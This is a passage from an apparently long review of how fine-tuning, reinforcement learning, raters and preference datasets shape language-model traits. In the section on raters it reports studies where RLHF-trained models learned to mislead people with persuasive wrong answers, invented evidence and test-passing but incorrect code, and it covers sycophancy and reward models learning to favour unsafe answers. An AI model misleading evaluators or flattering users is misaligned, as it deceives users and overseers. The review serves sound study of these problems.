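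|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

The DPO results fit the explanation well. DPO training on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs had moved stances on these topics by at most 0.13, while training on the contrasting pairs moved the favoured stance by 0.44 to 0.90. The PPO and SimPO results fit less well. With both algorithms, support for climate action rose more after training on the ordinary pairs than on pairs written to promote it (0.20 against 0.05 for PPO, and 0.27 against 0.24 for SimPO), apparently from the same starting model. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

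The comparison between algorithms is also confounded by learning rate. Bhatia and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate 20 times higher than the one they used for PPO and SimPO, so DPO may have moved further partly because it took bigger steps. They credit PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and they did find that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. For models that started from Alpaca, they report shifts of up to 0.54, which would contradict the claim that PPO preserves stances. However, these figures are identical for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be a mistake.

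The fine-tuning data are therefore a sensible place to look first for the source of a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety properties of Google's Gemini models. But preference training can override a trait established in fine-tuning when the chosen and rejected answers differ in that trait, so an investigator has to check the preference pairs before ruling that stage out.

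### What reinforcement learning adds to the starting model

Comparing checkpoints shows what a model does at each stage of training, but it can miss what the model has become ready to learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5%. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Someone comparing only the scores before and after reinforcement learning would attribute both gains to the reward, although much of the difference between them came from earlier training.

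Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that it only brings out existing abilities, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92). Pass@k at high k therefore measures how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

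Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better at small k but base models overtook them at large k, across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what the model could solve.

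Later work has repeated the basic result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then gave each model a small number of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, before reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a similar finding on a Qwen model "decisive", but that test had only 30 problems, so each problem was worth 3.3 points.

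Clay and colleagues studied the limit by changing coverage. In the film-quotation experiment, they fine-tuned copies of each model to make the quotation more or less likely before reinforcement learning. Under a sparse reward, given only for the exact quotation, the model that had reached only 10% reached 98.7% after fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 14%. A copy that started at zero stayed at zero. The copies shared an architecture and a reward, so this is good evidence that coverage made the difference.

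The starting rate that training needs varies with the task. One model started at 3.9% on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and training with a sparse reward raised this only to about 10%. A slightly lower starting rate had been enough for the quotation.

The partial credit that helped with the quotation is a *dense* reward. Clay and colleagues gave an answer a higher score the fewer single-character edits it needed to match the target. For the AIME problem, another language model awarded points for five steps of the solution, with later steps worth more. The success rate on that problem then rose from 3.9% to 92%. On the quotation, a model that started at 0.3% reached only 7% even with the dense reward.

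Clay and colleagues present these results as evidence against Yue and colleagues' view, since a good enough reward taught behaviours that the starting model almost never produced. The AIME result is weak evidence against that view, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so pass@64 would already count the problem as within its reach. The models that started at zero never produced the full target under either reward. One of them did learn from partial credit on the AIME problem. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer could earn, but it never gave the right answer in the final test.

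The two views conflict less when we account for the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Their pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, by as much as 42 points.

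Pretraining still had to supply the basic skills. Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems set in a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's skills to hard problems in that setting when the simple ones made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to this dispute depends on the starting model. If the model can already produce whole solutions, training amplifies them. If it can carry out each step but rarely combines them, training has to teach the combination. If the model can't carry out the steps, it has to learn them first. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far, although most of it comes from small models and short training runs.

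Amplification is the natural first guess for the habits usually investigated this way, such as flattery and favourite words, because they take no skill to produce and are common in pretraining text. The investigator can check by sampling the starting model many times, but a trait that never appears in 10,000 samples could still have a rate as high as about 0.03%. In a training run that samples 500,000 answers, a behaviour with a rate of 0.01% would appear about 50 times, and the reward could reinforce it.

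### Running a random-reward control

Reinforcement learning can change a model even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models.

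Random rewards favour good and bad answers equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from training on them to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. The rule therefore limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so training can strengthen what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing code without running it, and training with random rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to more than 90%.

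Wu and colleagues argue for a simpler cause, that random rewards helped the same Qwen model recall answers from pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark from after Qwen's release, the figure was zero. The model had evidently seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards helped reliably.

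Memorisation cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues also found large gains on new problems. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also dispute the clipping explanation. They found that clipping makes a model's answers more uniform, but that this alone does not improve them. They suggest that stronger models benefit because random rewards harm them less. Mao and colleagues found that this cannot fully explain the gains either. When they trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same answers and random rewards, the later one still improved more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the earlier explanations and treats the question as open.

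The effect also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics improved. When they used 10,000 varied prompts from WildChat instead, the model gained little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. Training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32% but left general knowledge and instruction-following largely intact. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed. The narrow sets were also far smaller, so the model saw each prompt many more times, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of repetition and subject matter.

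Mao and colleagues also isolated the role of the prompt, by replacing the questions with random tokens and rewarding the answers at random. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

Before crediting a reward with a trait, an investigator should run a control with random rewards, using the same starting checkpoint, prompts and number of updates. For a reward model, the investigator can shuffle the scores among the answers to each prompt, which preserves their distribution but breaks their link to content. For DPO, the investigator can swap the chosen and rejected labels at random. If the trait increases as much in the control as in the real run, the increase is no evidence that the reward favoured it. In the Qwen experiment,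 the control accounts for 21.4 of the 29.1 points, so the correctness of the rewards could explain only the remaining 7.7.

The investigator needs several control runs with different random seeds, all from the checkpoint where the real training began, because results can vary widely between runs and between checkpoints. Across 12 OLMo-2 checkpoints from the same stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The 26.8-point gain came mainly from four of the eight runs at that checkpoint.

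## The raters: who judges answers and what they favour

If a trait grew more during preference training than in a random-reward control, the next step is to examine the judgements behind the reward. An investigator needs to know which answers the raters chose and what a model did after training on those choices, but most studies of raters cover only the choices.

### What to find out about the raters

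Raters may be contractors, crowdworkers from sites such as Prolific and Upwork, users of a public website, or other language models. The investigator should find out how the developers recruited and paid them, what the guidelines said, how long they spent on each answer, what they could check, and how often they agreed with each other.

Raters' recruitment and instructions differ widely, even among public datasets. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on answers to their own prompts. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared sets of four answers, in a project designed to record differences in values. These groups can have opposite preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that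 deflected unethical requests, while Arena voters strongly disliked refusals. A developer who mixes the two datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

Time limits determine what a rater can check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave readers three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read in full. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had more reason to be careful than raters on a flat fee.

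Many raters pay little attention. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people through Prolific at about $15 an hour and discarded the ratings of 187. Most of the 187 had failed test items that told them which button to click. A developer with looser checks would train on those raters' choices. Raters may also consult a chatbot, in which case a label recorded as human partly reflects a model's preferences.

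Agreement between raters is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because raters who use the same shortcut will agree on the same mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

### When groups of raters disagree

Suppose 60% of raters like blunt answers and choose the blunt one in 90% of comparisons, while the other 40% like gentle answers and choose the blunt one in only 10%. The blunt answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes learns a reward difference of log(0.58/0.42), about 0.32, which is a mild preference for bluntness that no rater in the example has. Separate models for the two groups would learn differences of about +2.2 and −2.2.

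Training can then turn this mild average preference into an extreme policy. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.32 multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by about 25. A model that started out blunt half the time would end up blunt 96% of the time, even though 40% of the raters nearly always prefer the less blunt answer. If the groups were the same size, the votes would split evenly and the reward model would neither reward nor penalise bluntness.

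To detect this, an investigator needs to know who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded this information in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of the prompts that Bhatia and colleagues used to track models' opinions. They paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models about subjects the participants chose. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less.

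The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places when only US participants' ratings were counted, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa. Another small model, Zephyr, did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants also produced unstable rankings among the top ten models.

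No model was most people's favourite. When the most popular model among US participants appeared alongside three random rivals, people rated it highest 45% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction across the US sample tended to be higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

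Kirk and colleagues measured preferences between existing models and did not train a model on the ratings. Their results show that the choice of raters could change what training selects for, but not how much it would change a trained model.

### Confident answers and errors that raters miss

Raters find some faults much more easily than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked answers for ten kinds of error and another group scored the same answers for overall quality. Raters agreed at 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal but at only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Refusals also lowered the overall score most, and factual errors much less. A reward built from overall scores would therefore penalise refusals more heavily than factual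 errors.

Asking about each fault separately did not fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to be false. Raters still marked more factual errors in these answers, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the details.

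To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was confident. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own marks are an imperfect standard.

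The evidence that training passes this bias on to models is much weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sounded more confident than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. But the two models also differed in size and training data, and Command had also had some training on preference scores, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters. Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary.

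Wen and colleagues trained models and measured how well people could judge their answers. For questions about long passages, they trained one model against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then hired 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training.

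| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | Wrong answers that people accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, argument reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

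Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the passage task. The software cut the passages so short during training that, by their estimate, 86–88% of questions became unanswerable, which meant the model being trained could seldom learn to answer correctly. The reward models never received the passages, so the reward could only favour answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena version with full passages, a newer base model and written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

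According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Real raters do often judge claims they can't check, but the original paper described its setup as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. The critics' evidence is also partial, because they did not repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three models. The programming result has a milder version of the original study's flaw, since about a third of the problems lost part of their text. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

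I think a narrower version of the result still holds. If neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts, training can make wrong answers more persuasive to people in a hurry. We don't know how often ordinary training has this effect. An investigator who finds a model giving wrong but convincing answers should therefore check what information the raters and the reward model had, as well as what the guidelines said.

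### Do raters prefer agreeable answers?

The best-known explanation for sycophancy is that raters reward it, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, with other measured features held fixed. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

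Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with one that persuasively agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The crowdworkers had no internet access, and the researchers had picked the agreeing answers from thousands of samples for their persuasiveness. Because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions, the experiment tested whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, not whether they favoured answers that confirmed their own views.

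*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, found a weaker and less uniform preference. It separated agreement with valid claims, which is often appropriate, from agreement with claims that call for correction. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

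| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Arena voters, who judged answers to their own prompts, favoured agreement most strongly where it was least appropriate. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement in such cases. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their raters, so the comparison cannot show that the raters caused the difference.

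The two analyses also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues held other features fixed, so their estimate resembles a selection gradient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted all the pairs without such controls, so their gaps resemble a selection differential and include any tendency for agreeable answers to be better in other ways. Most of the gaps look small partly because ties were common. When the two answers in an HH-RLHF or Arena pair differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Training could amplify that margin considerably if the reward model learned it and nothing offset it.

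The effect of raters' preferences on trained models is less clear. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy while Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted partly to human choices. During this training, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training had contributed. Sharma and colleagues also used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, and the picked answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The raters' choices were the same in both cases, so they cannot fully explain either result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human choices.

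Human preference data probably contribute to sycophancy, but how much depends on who the raters are and whose claims they are judging. Users who rate replies to their own messages, as in the GPT-4o update, are a more likely source of sycophancy than annotators who rate replies to someone else.

### Overused words such as "delve"

Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". One popular theory is that the overuse comes from raters in African countries, where companies have hired many raters and where such words may be more common. Juzek and Ward tested whether raters favour these words.

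Juzek and Ward began by comparing the base and finished assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model. Both continued about 9,900 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and used "underscore" about 29 times as often. Juzek and Ward attribute such differences mainly to preference training. However, the assistant had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which can pass on habits from whichever model wrote the examples. Testing a checkpoint from between the two stages would help to separate their effects.

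The researchers had the assistant write many versions of 50 abstracts, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of the suspect words. The raters came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, and 90% of the raters were from Africa. They chose the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time, across 4,039 ratings.

The evidence for even this small preference is weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.01 suggests. Juzek and Ward's main test, which produced that value, treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between texts, but they tested its estimate against zero when they should have tested it against 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard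 errors above an even split.

If the preference is real, a reward model that captured it exactly would learn a difference of about 0.10. With β at 0.1, this would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6. That shift is noticeable but far too small to explain an 80-fold increase in one word. Raters also seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

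The experiment also provides little evidence about "delve" itself, because Juzek and Ward removed texts containing any of 21 notorious words that readers had begun to associate with AI. In an earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words. They suggested there that rushed raters may judge a text by its vocabulary because that is quicker than judging its content. If so, the cause would be the raters' working conditions rather than their dialect. The 2025 experiment cannot distinguish the two, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere and no group with more time. Juzek and Ward also did not train a model on the ratings. Human feedback remains a plausible contributor to these habits, but nobody has yet shown that it is the main cause.

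### Raters that are models

Many preference labels now come from language models, which are cheaper and faster than people. In one common method, a developer writes principles, such as "choose the answer that is less likely to help someone cause harm". A judge model reads a principle, a prompt and two answers, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choice becomes the preference label for that pair. People still choose the principles, but the judge's interpretation of them determines what training selects for. For Claude 2's reward model, Anthropic used human judgements for helpfulness and model judgements for harmlessness.

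Researchers often use the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu and OLMo models for this kind of study because their training data are public. For much of the preference data behind Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, GPT-4o scored answers from several models on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average became the chosen one. In much of Olmo 3's preference data, the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, as in the pairs that Liu and colleagues used. For Olmo 3, both were Qwen models, and no judge compared their answers. An investigator trying to explain a habit of these models should look at which answers GPT-4o scores highly, or at how the two Qwen models differ, before looking at human annotators.

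A judge's instructions can favour a trait without naming it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that might lead a judge to favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

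They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps against each rubric, and against a paired rubric that favoured the opposite value. On a separate set of test prompts, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite value and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the paired models was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

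Only the rubric changed within each pair, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the studies of human raters above. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions.

A model that judges answers may also favour its own style. One Apertus 1.5 judge also wrote candidate answers, and it supplied about five times its equal share of the chosen ones, although its answers may have been better. An investigator can test for favouritism by having people or an unrelated model judge a sample of the same answers with the writers' identities hidden. If the original judge's answers win much less often in this test, the original labels probably favoured its style. Using a second model is the weaker check, because models trained on similar text may favour the same styles.

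## Reading a preference dataset before training on it

Raters' choices reach a model as preference pairs. A dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many for anyone to read, but an investigator can calculate how the chosen answers tend to differ from the rejected ones. This needs no training run, so developers can also do it to learn what a dataset would reward before they train on it.

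### Which traits a dataset can reward

A preference dataset can reward a trait only if the trait varies within its pairs. Suppose that an answer's reward is b₁ × politeness + b₂ × accuracy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

σ(b₁ × (politeness of A − politeness of B) + b₂ × (accuracy of A − accuracy of B))

If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the first difference is always zero, and the labels fit equally well whether b₁ is 5, 0 or −5. A developer who wants a polite model and collects only polite answers therefore gets no information about politeness from the comparisons. Training may still shift politeness through the shared weights, but the labels do not favour either direction.

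Movva and colleagues call the traits that differ between the two answers in a pair a dataset's *measurable preferences*. Its *expressed preferences* are the traits that also predict which answer the raters chose. In 14% of pairs in Community Alignment, for example, one answer recommends minimalist, budget-friendly choices and the other doesn't. This preference is measurable but not expressed, because on average the difference had no effect on which answer the raters chose.

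How developers generate the answers determines which preferences raters can express. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The answers from PRISM's many models differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the subject. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with "diverse values", which differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. Collecting more votes on PRISM's pairs would reveal little about differences that its answers rarely show. A developer can check for such gaps before paying anyone to label the pairs.

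### Finding differences without a list

Many studies of preference data, including Sharma and colleagues' work on sycophancy, start from a list of traits the researchers suspect matter. Movva and colleagues instead wanted to find traits nobody had thought to list.

They first turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model, from OpenAI, produces 1,536 numbers per answer. They then subtract answer B's embedding from answer A's, which largely cancels what the two answers have in common, such as their topic.

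The individual numbers in this difference have no obvious meaning, so the next step is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a fixed set of features and rebuilds each difference from only a few of them. Movva and colleagues trained a separate one for each dataset, with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. Larger sets of features contained more near-duplicates and predicted the raters' choices no better. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature. If a feature tracks emojis, +2 means that A uses more of them, and −2 means that B does.

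For each feature, GPT-5 then read five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and proposed a short description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, a smaller model read 300 other pairs and judged which answer in each pair fitted it better. Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, only 4.9 passed.

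So far the method has not used the labels. The last step brings them in, with a separate regression for each feature:

P(A is chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice with the difference in length held fixed, γ does the same for length, and α is a constant. Movva and colleagues report the result as a *change in win rate*, which is how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival, minus how often it wins when it has less. They shuffled the order of the answers, so the two rates should add up to about 100%. A change of −31 points then means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time.

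Two checks suggest that the features capture something real. The first used written explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had given for their choices, which the method never used. A model judged that 60.4% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features. The second check showed that the features predicted the labels fairly well, averaging 0.672 across five datasets on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766.

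### What seven datasets reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. The results therefore apply more to advice, opinion and creative writing than to mathematics or code. The Reddit data consist of pairs of comments on the same post, with upvotes as the label. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The table gives some of the features that Movva and colleagues found. The third column shows how often a preference was measurable, and the last shows what raters expressed.

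| Dataset | How one answer differs from the other | Pairs that differ in this way | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives direct, practical suggestions | 24% | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | 16% | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
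| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | 9% | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal reply | 42% | −34 |

Raters in most of the datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting. Few other preferences were shared across so many datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them.

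An average can also hide disagreement within one dataset. The strongest preference in Community Alignment was for lists over paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs.

The most worrying results came from Chatbot Arena, where three of the five strongest preferences were potentially unsafe. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other fulfilled it, and voters nearly always chose the one that fulfilled it. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points. This penalty remained after excluding every pair with an explicit refusal, so a dislike of being refused can't fully explain it.

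Movva and colleagues then tested whether these labels affect what a reward model learns. They swapped chosen and rejected in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a small Llama reward model on the result. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original labels. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to favour unsafe answers. Scores on other subjects barely changed.

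This is good evidence that a small group of labels caused the reward model to penalise refusals. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers did not train one against either reward model. The same pairs also affect public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Chatbot Arena's scores with the swapped labels, the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

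### Writing principles or testing a list

Another way to summarise a dataset is to have a language model write down the rules that the raters seem to have followed. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which reverses the procedure in which a judge model labels pairs by written principles. They show a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar proposals and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and either votes for one answer or marks the principle as irrelevant. Each principle is scored by its correct votes minus its incorrect ones, and the highest-scoring principles form the final list, or *constitution*.

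To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a judge model and counted how often the judge reproduced the original labels on new pairs. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels, a constitution did not help GPT-4o, which agreed with most of the labels without one. Reversing every label gave a more informative test. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the labels when it picked the better answer without a constitution, and with 66% when it followed one derived from 65 reversed pairs. The constitution evidently contained information about the labels that was missing from the judge's default judgments.

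Different lists of principles can reproduce the same labels about equally well, so high agreement doesn't show that the raters had those principles in mind. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. Agreement also depends on the judge, which has to interpret the principles. GPT-4o followed the constitutions on the reversed labels, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same ones.

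Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from theirs and the ten strongest principles from the other on each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and missed Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight principles and four features remained significant in a regression that included both sets. Movva and colleagues were testing their own method, but they too conclude that the two methods can complement each other.

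An investigator who already suspects a particular trait may need neither method. A judge model can read each pair and pick the answer that shows more of the trait, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of agreement, and a regression can then estimate the trait's effect. With a judge, the definition stays the same across datasets, whereas an autoencoder learns different features from each one. Movva and colleagues therefore used a judge for their comparisons between datasets, such as the one about jokes. They had it score 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets on 12 traits chosen from the autoencoder results. For most investigations, it makes sense to find candidate traits with an open-ended search and then measure them using fixed definitions.

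### Predicting what Dolci would teach

Unlike these studies, Bhalla and colleagues trained a chatbot to see whether it picked up the preferences they had found. They analysed Dolci, the public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo 3 models. They predicted how DPO on those pairs would change a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then trained the model and compared the results with their predictions.

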